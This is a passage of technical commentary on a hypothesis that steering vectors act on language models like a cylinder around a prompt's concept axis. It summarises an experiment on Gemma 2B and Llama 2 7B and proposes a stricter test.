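v = α₁a₁ + α₂a₂ + … + α_n a_n

where each aᵢ is the fixed direction of one concept and αᵢ is how much that concept changes. The concept directions can overlap. The vector v is the axis of a cylinder around that prompt. A general steering vector usually has one part along the axis and another at right angles to it. According to the hypothesis, the perpendicular part helps if it lies in a sector where the target concept outweighs the others, and otherwise it delays or suppresses the concept.

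If there are more concepts than dimensions, different combinations of concepts can produce the same v, so v doesn't determine which sectors help. Two prompts with the same axis may therefore respond differently to the same steering vector. This would explain why steering can fail on some prompts even when each concept has exactly one direction.

Gao and colleagues tested the hypothesis on 100 concepts in Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. Shrinking the perpendicular part of a steering vector made the target concept appear only at higher strengths but kept the text coherent for longer. They also found almost no correlation (−0.034) between how similar two prompts' axes were and how similarly the prompts responded to steering.

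Both results fit the hypothesis but support it only weakly. Shrinking one part of a vector makes the whole vector shorter, so we would expect weaker steering and less damage to the text even if there were no cylinder. The missing correlation could come from noise or from many other differences between prompts. A better test would shrink the perpendicular part while keeping the vector's total length fixed, then rotate that part without changing its size. If the hypothesis is right, the rotation alone should determine whether the concept appears, and the rotations that help should differ between prompts with nearly the same axis.
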